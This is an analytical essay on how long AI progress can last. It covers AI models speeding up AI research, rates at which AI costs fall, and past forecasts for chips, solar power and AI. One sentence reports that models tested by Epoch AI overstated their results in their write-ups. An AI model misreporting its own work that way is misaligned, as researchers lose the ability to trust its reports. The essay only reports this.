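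Growth in AI spending is therefore likely to slow sharply within about five years, and certainly within ten. Chips kept improving for more than four decades with only a slow rise in research spending, which the industry could sustain. To improve for as long, AI would have to keep up its pace after spending on it stops multiplying every year.

### AI as a source of research effort

AI might keep improving because it now does part of AI research. Better models could supply the extra research effort that chip companies had to get by hiring more people.

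The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, interviewed staff and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain.

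AI's share was probably smaller at first. According to the METR report quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. New methods can also speed up progress without feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

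METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The benchmarks cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment for its work and saw most of the data it asked for, but Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

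Individual researchers report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its newest model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treats this as very weak evidence. A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests a lower figure. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that trade would leave output unchanged if agents made each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6).

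Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating for the estimate. The estimate shows a rapid change in who does the work, but not how much faster the work gets done. A model could lead a quarter of all projects and add little if those were the easy ones.

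OpenAI reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) includes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The agents' success also varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

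Invention seems to be much harder for AI than carrying out a plan. In a test described in Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar failure. Agents wrote papers on two unpublished research questions, and the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both papers.

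This is compatible with METR's finding. Researchers with plenty of ideas can progress twice as fast if AI writes the code and runs the experiments. The OpenAI researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited all its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

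### When feedback would outpace rising difficulty

Whether AI can keep speeding up its own progress depends on two numbers. The first, h, is the factor by which each doubling of AI's performance increases the research needed for the next doubling. The second, k, is the factor by which each doubling increases the research effort available, with spending held constant. Each doubling then takes h/k times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if k is larger than h and slows if k is smaller.

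Nobody has a reliable value of h for AI. The table borrows 1.14 from chips and assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| Increase in research effort per doubling (k) | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (1.00) | 3.3 years | 19 years |
| 5% (1.05) | 2.1 years | 15 years |
| 14% (1.14) | 1 year | 10 years |
| 30% (1.30) | Under 4 months | 6 years |

Small differences in k therefore matter a lot. In the last row, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about eight years. That can't happen, so a limit on computing power or on the algorithms would have to end the acceleration.

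A single jump in research speed cannot sustain acceleration. With h at 1.14, doubling the research effort once offsets the rising difficulty of about five doublings of performance. If performance triples every year, difficulty cancels the benefit in a little over three years. METR's finding that the pace has doubled fits either a one-off jump of this kind or a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger. Telling them apart will take several more years of data, or at least several more generations of models.

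Faster coding alone is unlikely to keep k high. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its original speed. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

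Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks the gain is larger and calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026), though others at METR disagree. If projects needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who spent no time on coding could complete at most twice as many projects and would have no use for eight times as much code. They must therefore be getting something from the code beyond that doubling, perhaps by running more trials in place of careful thought. But the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old. One reply to Kwa describes using the extra code to test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

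Running more copies of a model would not help much either if each copy had to wait for computing power to test its ideas. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. AI research also costs money. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Until that work gets cheaper, budgets will limit AI researchers as they limit human ones.

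METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

For k to stay above h, AI would have to take over the work that now slows researchers down, such as choosing which ideas to try and judging the results. It could also find ways to learn as much from smaller, cheaper experiments. Each new model would have to be better at these tasks than the last, by enough to make up for the remaining problems being harder.

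Chips have had a weaker loop of this kind for decades, since engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. Although those computers became millions of times more powerful, the industry still needed 18 times as much research spending to keep up its pace. But design software never chose the research direction. People still choose it at OpenAI, though one researcher interviewed for the November report had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

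## How fast AI is getting cheaper, measured against the older technologies

Researchers have used several methods to estimate how fast a given level of AI performance gets cheaper, and their results range from less than twofold to more than 70-fold a year. The rate matters when using older technologies to judge how long AI could keep improving, because if costs can fall only so far, a faster fall reaches that limit sooner.

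### Epoch AI's measure of the price of thought

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full study that Roodman and Bye summarise, put the fall at 13-fold a year. Pplware lists the five tests they used. Two are in mathematics: a mock version of AIME, an American school competition, and FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder. Two are games of skill, Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles, and the fifth is GPQA Diamond. The data for all five begin in 2023. The method has three steps:

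1. Multiply the number of tokens a model uses on a question by the price per token. This gives the cost per question.
2. For each score on each test, find the cheapest model that had reached it by a given date.
3. Measure how fast this lowest cost falls, and average the results over scores and tests.

The first step matters because reasoning models write long chains of text before they answer. If one model's price per token is half another's but it writes ten times as many tokens, it costs five times as much per question, even though it looks cheaper when only token prices are compared.

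On average, the lowest cost fell 47% a quarter. That leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year, a roughly 13-fold drop. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Averaged over the five tests, the cost drops 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. Only three of the five tests show this slowing. One possible explanation, untested in the study, is that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up.

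This pattern complicates any comparison with solar modules. A watt of solar capacity is a single service that people bought for decades, while the 13-fold average mixes new AI capabilities with older ones. If the rate of cost decline for a given score keeps shrinking by the same proportion every two years, the cost falls about 220-fold in the first two years but only another 20-fold in all the years that follow. The rate could also become steady, and a record that starts in 2023 is too short to show which will happen.

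An earlier example fits the fast first stage. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold in about two years, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, find a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They also measure the cost of running a whole test, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They leave out any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, and then fit an equation of the form

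log(cost) = a + b × performance + c × time

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost at constant performance, which is a 5.3-fold fall on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and an 11.7-fold fall on the mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the estimate is a 4.7-fold fall, but it comes from 13 data points, and the interval is so wide that costs may not have fallen.

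Gundlach and colleagues, like Epoch AI, find that recently reached levels of performance get cheaper fastest. Costs fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. An average rate of decline therefore depends heavily on how many recently reached levels it includes.

That may help explain some of the higher estimates. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a 73-fold fall per year on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* finds that costs on one coding test halved every 2.4 months (32-fold a year) or faster, depending on how one fits the trend. Rapid falls evidently also occur outside Epoch AI's five tests.

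Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower decline. Zhu estimates a single capability score for each model from many benchmarks, and then calculates how list prices per token changed at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used it for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The average list price rose by about 11%.
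2. The average model on sale also became more capable. At the prices of the time, that much extra capability would have cost about 2.4 times as much.
3. Dividing 2.4 by 1.11 gives a fall of about 2.2-fold in 18 months, or 1.7-fold a year.

Part of the gap comes from which models each study counts. Epoch AI's method assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index covers every model on sale, popular or not. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, Zhu found that prices fell 7-fold a year, or 22-fold when weighting the models by usage.

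But even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. The remaining gap may come from newer models needing fewer tokens to answer a question. If a new model needs a tenth as many tokens, the answer becomes ten times cheaper even at the same price per token. Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest models, all from a single date in the summer of 2026, which isn't enough to show whether token use explains the gap.

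Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. This is only weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because prices fall in steps when new models arrive, and two months account for half of the index's total decline. OpenAI also cut the price of one model sharply at the end of July, too late to affect most of the data.

For a buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest model that can do the job, the best-supported estimate seems to be that prices fall 5- to 13-fold a year. Buyers who stay with the same model save far less, because the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, according to Zhu.

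### Algorithms, chips and profit margins

Prices can fall because the technology improves or because sellers accept less profit. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies offer the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The prices of these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME. They attribute any faster fall in the prices of other models to competition, then divide the remaining fall by the fall in chip costs to find how much algorithms contributed.

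| Cause of the yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| More competition | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper chips | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

On both tests, algorithms contribute a little more than threefold a year. The figure for chips is based on a 30% annual fall in the cost of computation, but the title of the source cited for it gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar, a smaller improvement of 1.3-fold. Epoch AI's more recent figure for AI chips is 1.49-fold. With either of those figures, algorithms contribute between 3.1- and 3.6-fold, so the choice makes little difference.

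The confidence intervals matter more because they are wide, running from about 1.4- to 7.9-fold. "Algorithms" here also covers everything that competition and chips don't explain, including better training data and small models trained on larger models' answers. If the companies that run open-weight models sell below cost, the figure includes that subsidy too.

A price cut in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna to a fifth of what it had been, $0.20 per million input tokens (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said that its larger model, Sol, had rewritten some of the software that runs on its chips, and that this and related work had cut the cost of serving models by 20%. That saving accounts for a factor of 1.25 in the fivefold price cut, which leaves a factor of four to explain. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*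 also credits improvements to the models and to the software around them. OpenAI may also have accepted a lower margin.

If Epoch AI used Luna's new price, that one price cut accounts for a factor of up to five in the 725-fold fall in price on GPQA Diamond since January 2025. Without the cut, the price would have fallen about 145-fold, which is still 28-fold a year.

Changes in margins and subsidies explain less of a price fall measured over a longer period. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If sellers charged five times their running costs at the start and half of them at the end, that would account for a factor of ten, and the remaining 220-fold fall would still be sixfold a year. Over a single year, the same change in margins would explain almost the entire fall. The high rates measured just after a model reaches a new score cover short periods, so they are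 the least reliable guide to technical progress.

### Training to the test

Companies can also train models specifically to do well on popular tests, so a small, cheap model might match an expensive one's score without being as useful. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge this risk. Hindustan Times adds that such training cannot explain the whole fall in price.

Zhu's study gives some idea of how large the effect could be. It uses ten benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. Of the nine Zhu could check, six worked differently for models released in different years, even after allowing for overall capability. Later models may have seen the questions in training, but other differences between the generations could also be the cause.

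Removing the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models or the measured gain in their average capability. But without those benchmarks, a given increase in capability corresponded to a smaller difference in price, so the same gain translated into a smaller estimated fall in price. The estimated yearly fall shrank from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold under one statistical treatment, and from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold under another. Under the treatment that Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

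On a logarithmic scale, the two larger reductions remove a little over half of the decline. If Epoch AI's rate were exaggerated in the same proportion, the true rate would be about threefold a year. This is a rough illustration, because the two studies use different tests and methods. The fall might also be slower on the games because companies train their models less for them, since they have less reason to advertise a high score on Mystery Game Puzzles than on a mathematics competition. But it may be harder to make AI cheaper at games.

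Even a test score obtained honestly is only a proxy for useful work. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, a reader using the name Mira wrote that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person's approval, and that the cost of finished work probably falls much more slowly. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had fallen or risen.

### The older technologies at AI's speed

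Epoch AI compares its result with the prices of four older technologies. The table adds solar modules, using Rosling's prices. The last column shows how long the price of AI would take to fall as much in total if it fell 13-fold a year.

| Technology | Period | Cheaper each year | Price halves every | Total fall | Time at AI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for US homes | 1892–1973 (81 years) | 1.05-fold | 14 years | About 50-fold | 1.5 years |
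| Solar modules | 1975–2022 (47 years) | 1.14-fold | 5.3 years | 450-fold | 2.4 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 (33 years) | 1.16-fold | 4.7 years | About 130-fold | 1.9 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 (24 years) | 1.84-fold | 1.1 years | About 2 million-fold | 5.7 years |
| Computation | 1940–2001 (61 years) | 1.51-fold | 1.7 years | About 80 billion-fold | 9.8 years |

AI's price halves about every 3.2 months. Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper 18 times as fast as batteries, by which they mean that its price halves 18 times as often.

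The last column comes from

years at AI's rate = ln(total fall) ÷ ln(13)

If AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, it would take 1.9 years to match the 130-fold fall in battery prices (ln 130 / ln 13 = 4.9 / 2.56). It would take 9.8 years to match the 80-billion-fold fall in the price of computation (25.1 / 2.56).

Some of the periods cover more of a technology's price decline than others. The electricity series ends in 1973, just before higher fuel costs reversed the decline. The computation series ends in 2001, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out, although computation kept getting cheaper. Using the 47 doublings that AI Impacts counted up to 2014 raises the last figure from 9.8 years to 12.7. The total for DNA sequencing is much larger than the 190,000-fold fall to 2022 in the US government's figures, so it depends heavily on recent prices and on the adjustment for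 inflation.

The comparison also uses only three to five years of data for AI but averages over several decades for the older technologies, whose prices sometimes fell faster than those averages. Between 2008 and 2012, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 1.45 each year. That was well above their long-term average rate but far below every AI estimate that tracks the lowest price of reaching a given test score.

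### Why the two readings disagree

At 13-fold a year, the price of AI fell about 2,200-fold in three years, more than the price of electricity, solar modules or batteries fell over their entire records. There is no particular reason for AI's total decline to match that of batteries, because the cost floor for batteries comes from their materials and the one for AI comes from electricity. If the totals did have to match, AI's decline would have ended in 2024 or 2025.

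Only DNA sequencing and computation still have larger total price declines than AI. Roodman and Bye cite coarser evidence that AI has been getting 13 times cheaper each year since November 2021. If so, it had become roughly 250,000 times cheaper by September 2026. At that rate, it would match the total decline for DNA sequencing in the summer of 2027, and the decline for computation up to 2001 about four years later.

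AI could improve for as long as batteries have only if it slowed down a great deal. If it became 13 times cheaper every year for 33 years, the length of the battery record, the total fall would be about 10^37-fold. Forethought estimates that about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement remain in algorithms and six in chips, or 18 together. At 13-fold a year, AI would use up all 18 in 16 years. That total is rough, partly because the estimate for algorithms concerns training a model, not running it, but it would have to be too low by a factor of 10^19 to allow 33 years at this rate.

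How sharply the two readings disagree depends on the rate for AI:

| AI's fall per year | Years to match batteries | Years to match solar modules | Years to match computation to 2001 | Years to use 18 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 16 |
| 5.3-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond) | 2.9 | 3.7 | 15 | 25 |
| 3-fold (roughly the share from algorithms) | 4.5 | 5.6 | 23 | 38 |
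| 1.7-fold (Zhu, price per token) | 9.6 | 12 | 49 | 81 |

At Zhu's rate, AI would take 49 years to match the total fall in the price of computation, which took 61 years. At Epoch AI's rate, it would take less than ten. If a limit on total improvement is what ends AI's progress, the faster rates therefore imply that it will end sooner.

### Limits that depend on the calendar

AI could stop getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to how much cheaper it has already become. If investors lost confidence in 2030 and stopped paying for new models and data centres, the fall in prices might slow that year whether they had dropped tenfold or a millionfold since 2026. New regulations could have the same effect, as they seem to have had on American nuclear power. If limits like these determine when the fall ends, the number of years an older technology kept getting cheaper is more relevant than the number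 of times its price halved.

The three causes that Gundlach and colleagues separate probably have different kinds of limit. Competition can lower a price only until it reaches cost, so its total contribution is limited and may run out soon. Gains from better algorithms are also limited in total, though that limit is probably distant. For chips, the limit is more on how fast they improve, because each generation needs new machines and factories.

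The fall in AI prices might therefore slow in stages. On the mock AIME, if competition stopped contributing, the yearly fall would shrink from 11.7-fold to 4.7-fold. If progress in algorithms then stopped as well, cheaper chips alone would still lower the price by about 30% a year. Counted in halvings, that is more than twice as fast as the long-term decline in battery prices, and it could continue for many years.

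Something similar happened to chips in the 1970s, when the number of components on a chip began doubling every two years instead of every year. That ended one run, defined as a period of improvement at a roughly steady rate, but chips kept improving for decades.

### The rising cost of the best models

The best performance available is getting more expensive, even though any given level of performance is getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. This can happen even as tokens get cheaper. In their example, the price of running a model falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

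Part of the apparent progress in AI has come from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was much smaller on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where the best models improved 12% to 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend.

The last few points on a benchmark can be expensive, as prices in September 2026 show. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Artificial Analysis index at $3.69 per task, up from $3.14 for Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and, going by the ratios in the article, cost a little over $1 per task, so Fable 5.1 cost about 3.5 times as much for five more points.

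Toby Ord has argued that improvements in what AI can do came largely from more expensive runs. Redwood Research disputes this, saying that his method greatly overestimates what models cost per hour. Redwood bases its argument on METR's data on the cost of AI compared with the cost of paying a person for the same task. Epoch AI responds to Ord that new abilities may not stay expensive for long.

Expensive frontier models also help keep the average fall in price high. The price of reaching a given score drops fastest just after a model first reaches it, so an average of 13-fold a year depends on models continuing to reach new scores. If the best models stopped improving for two years, prices for every existing score would enter the slower stage of decline, and the average would fall to about 4.7-fold a year or less. Cheap models may also improve more slowly, since some of them are trained on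 the answers of expensive ones. A slowdown in spending on the best models, which is likely within about five years, could therefore make existing AI abilities get cheaper more slowly too.

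## Forecasts of when improvement would end, for older technologies and for AI

One forecast is that AI spending will stop multiplying within about five years and that progress will slow with it. People have made similar forecasts about chips since the 1970s, and about solar power for almost as long as it has been for sale, so we can check how accurate they were.

### Predicted ends for chips

Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer, a process called optical lithography. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, describes how experts began to predict its end in 1977. They used a standard formula from optics:

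smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens and the coating. The experts took k to be about 1. They thought the aperture could not go much above 0.167, because a larger lens keeps a thinner layer in focus and manufacturers needed some margin for error. The light then in use had a wavelength of 436 nanometres, which gives features of 2.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The shortest wavelength that seemed practical, 240 nanometres, gives 1.44 micrometres. The experts thought the industry would need X-rays or electron beams to make smaller features, and they expected it to switch before 1990.

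The formula was correct, but its inputs changed. Lens makers raised the aperture to 0.43, manufacturers learned to work with a thinner layer in focus, and better coatings lowered k. By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres, which implied that the method would need replacing within three or four years. That forecast was also wrong. One of the tricks that kept the old method going was to distort the mask so that the blurred image came out in the right shape (Markov, 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*).

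According to Henderson, the experts mistook what lenses, coatings and customers could do at the time for absolute limits. The mistake was expensive, since IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. Gordon Moore made the same mistake. In a speech, he recalled expecting features to stop shrinking at about one micrometre, and later at a quarter of a micrometre (Moore 2003, *Keynote Transcript*). By 2003, the industry was producing features smaller than a tenth of a micrometre.

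Many later predictions were based on costs. According to Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, people in 1996 cited billion-dollar factories as a sign that the end of Moore's Law was close. *Why Quantum Information Processing*, from 2003, said that a factory might cost $40 billion by 2010. (Cross's estimate for 2016 was about $7 billion.) The 2003 paper also projected that by about 2020 a transistor would contain a single impurity atom, at which point the trend would stop making sense.

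In 2009 the research company iSuppli predicted that equipment would become too expensive for high-volume products in about five years, ending Moore's law (Burt, *Moore's Law Reaching End of Life, Study Says*, 2009). Robert Colwell of DARPA, the US military's research agency, made a similar argument to chip designers in *The Chip Design Game at the End of Moore's Law* (Colwell, 2013). He expected Moore's law to end between 2020 and 2022 (Trader, *Planning for Post Moore's Law*, 2014). The Semiconductor Industry Association then predicted that shrinking transistors would stop making economic sense after 2021 (MIT Technology Review, *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking*, 2016). *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016) adds that manufacturers would probably keep raising density by stacking transistors.

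| Made in | What would end, and when | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Optical lithography, before 1990 | Wavelength of light | Wrong by decades |
| 2003 | The density trend, about 2020 | One impurity atom per transistor | Density was still rising in 2025 |
| 2009 | Moore's law in volume production, 2014 | Cost of equipment | Wrong about density, possibly right about cost per transistor |
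| 2013 | Moore's law, 2020–2022 | Economics | Doubling had slowed to about three years by 2023 |
| 2016 | Shrinking transistors, 2021 | Cost | Density kept rising without stacking, but more slowly |

Whether iSuppli's 2009 forecast was right about cost depends on the record of transistor costs, which is disputed. Asterisk uses industry estimates in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, which would make iSuppli's predicted date, if anything, a little late. The forecast was plainly wrong about density, which kept increasing after that date.

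### Forecasts that chips would keep speeding up

Some forecasts were too optimistic. In 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected processors to run at 30 gigahertz by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). Processors in 2010 ran at about 4 gigahertz.

Two years before Gelsinger's forecast, *Clock Rate versus IPC*, by Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, simulated how a conventional processor would perform as its parts shrank. It found that performance could grow by at most 12.5% a year, after a decade of 50% to 60%. Over 17 years, performance would grow 7.4-fold at the new rate, compared with 1,720-fold at the old one. The industry's roadmap projected clock speeds of 10 gigahertz with 50-nanometre technology, while the more cautious of the paper's own cases gave 3.5 gigahertz. Markov reports that processors of the 45-nanometre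 generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

That forecast is impressive, but its reasoning was only partly right. Agarwal and colleagues were mainly concerned about wires, which get slower relative to transistors as both shrink, but clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. Their cautious case also had clock speeds rising to about 5 gigahertz in the generation after that, whereas actual speeds stayed almost flat.

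Moore's record is also mixed. His 1975 forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years was right about the new rate but wrong about when it would start. He had expected about five more years of doubling every year, largely because of a new kind of memory chip that proved unreliable. In the 2003 speech, about two years before clock speeds levelled off, he saw no sign that processors were improving more slowly. But he also called the growing leakage disconcerting and guessed that supply voltages would not fall much below one volt. By 2014 they had settled between 0.5 and 2 volts.

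The chip forecasts that came true were each about one measure, such as clock speed, voltage or perhaps cost per transistor, and chips kept improving in other ways. But a narrow forecast can still be wrong, as the lithography experts' was, even though they had a formula for the measure they chose.

This record probably makes predictions of an end look worse than they were, because people enjoy retelling the failures and nobody has collected all such forecasts in advance and scored them. In Chip History, G. D. Hutcheson claims a record of 38 to 0 on Moore's law, but he kept the score himself. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) attributes a more balanced view to Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap. He held that the right improvements had always overcome predicted engineering limits, but that it would be wrong to think fundamental limits don't exist. Asterisk reports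 that Gargini now expects lithography to reach its limits around 2029.

### Solar power, where the trend line beat the experts

In Scientific American's *Smaller, cheaper, faster*, Ramez Naam fitted a line to 30 years of solar module prices in 2011. Prices had fallen by an average of 7% a year, and he extended the line to forecast that modules would cost just over 50 cents a watt in 20 years. Four years later, *Is Moore’s Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?* (Naam, 2015) reported that they already cost 50 cents a watt. Even in Our World in Data's figures, which fall more slowly, the price had reached $0.38 by 2019, 12 years before Naam's date.

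The forecast was therefore much too pessimistic, and yet it was better than the official kind. Naam had assumed that the cost of complete solar systems would fall as fast as the price of modules. That makes it possible to compare his 7% with the 2,905 projections that Way and colleagues collected from energy-economy models:

| Yearly fall in system cost, 2010–2020 | Cost in 2020 if 2010 = 100 | Compared with the actual cost |
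|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 | 3.9 times too high |
| 6% (faster than any projection) | 54 | 2.7 times too high |
| 7% (Naam) | 48 | 2.5 times too high |
| 15% (actual) | 20 | – |

A blogger who simply extended a straight line made a more accurate forecast than any of the 2,905 projections. In the study by Meng and colleagues, surveys of experts were also less accurate than simple statistical models.

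Naam admits to several weaknesses in the 2011 piece. System costs did not fall quite as fast as module prices. He compared solar with the retail price of electricity, 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, although solar farms compete with wholesale prices of 6 or 7 cents. He also left out storage. But his prediction that solar would be competitive in the sunniest parts of the United States by 2015 or 2016 seems to have come true. He cites a 2015 bid to supply solar power in New Mexico at 4.2 cents, or about 6 cents without the tax credit, when electricity from a new gas plant cost about 6.6 cents.

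Extrapolating past trends gave more accurate forecasts than the experts did for solar power, but less accurate ones for clock speeds. One possible reason is that solar modules could get cheaper in many separate ways, while clock speeds depended on a single mechanism, and engineers could calculate when it would stop working. This is easy to say in hindsight, but a forecaster in 2000 would have had to know which kind of case each technology was.

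### How recent AI forecasts have done

In October, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Many came from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Todd was also on the panel and included his own forecasts.

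| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
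| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on both tests were more optimistic than those of most of the panel, but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

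The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable in standing to the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

Todd says he erred because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster trend continued. This could explain most of the misses in the table, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than five unrelated errors would be. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

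None of these forecasts was about when progress would end, though faster progress also brings any limit on total improvement closer.

Asterisk's 2023 article comes closer to forecasting an end to improvement. In one of its several scenarios, slow memory limits the growth of training, so computation could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and GPT-5 might not appear until 2040. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6. The article listed ways around the limit, but its calculation resembles the one lithography experts made in 1977, because it held fixed the number of times a model has to fetch data from memory, which engineers were able to change.

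### What the biological-anchors report got wrong

The most influential long-range forecast for AI is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when someone could afford it. The computation estimate was a weighted average of five guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. The date estimate combined growth in spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Cotra assumed that the gains from chips and algorithms would eventually level off. The median date was in the 2050s.

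*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review that Astral Codex Ten published in February 2026, finds that Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices. The big error was in algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year rather than the 1.3 times Cotra expected. Because of this and some smaller errors, Cotra forecast that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

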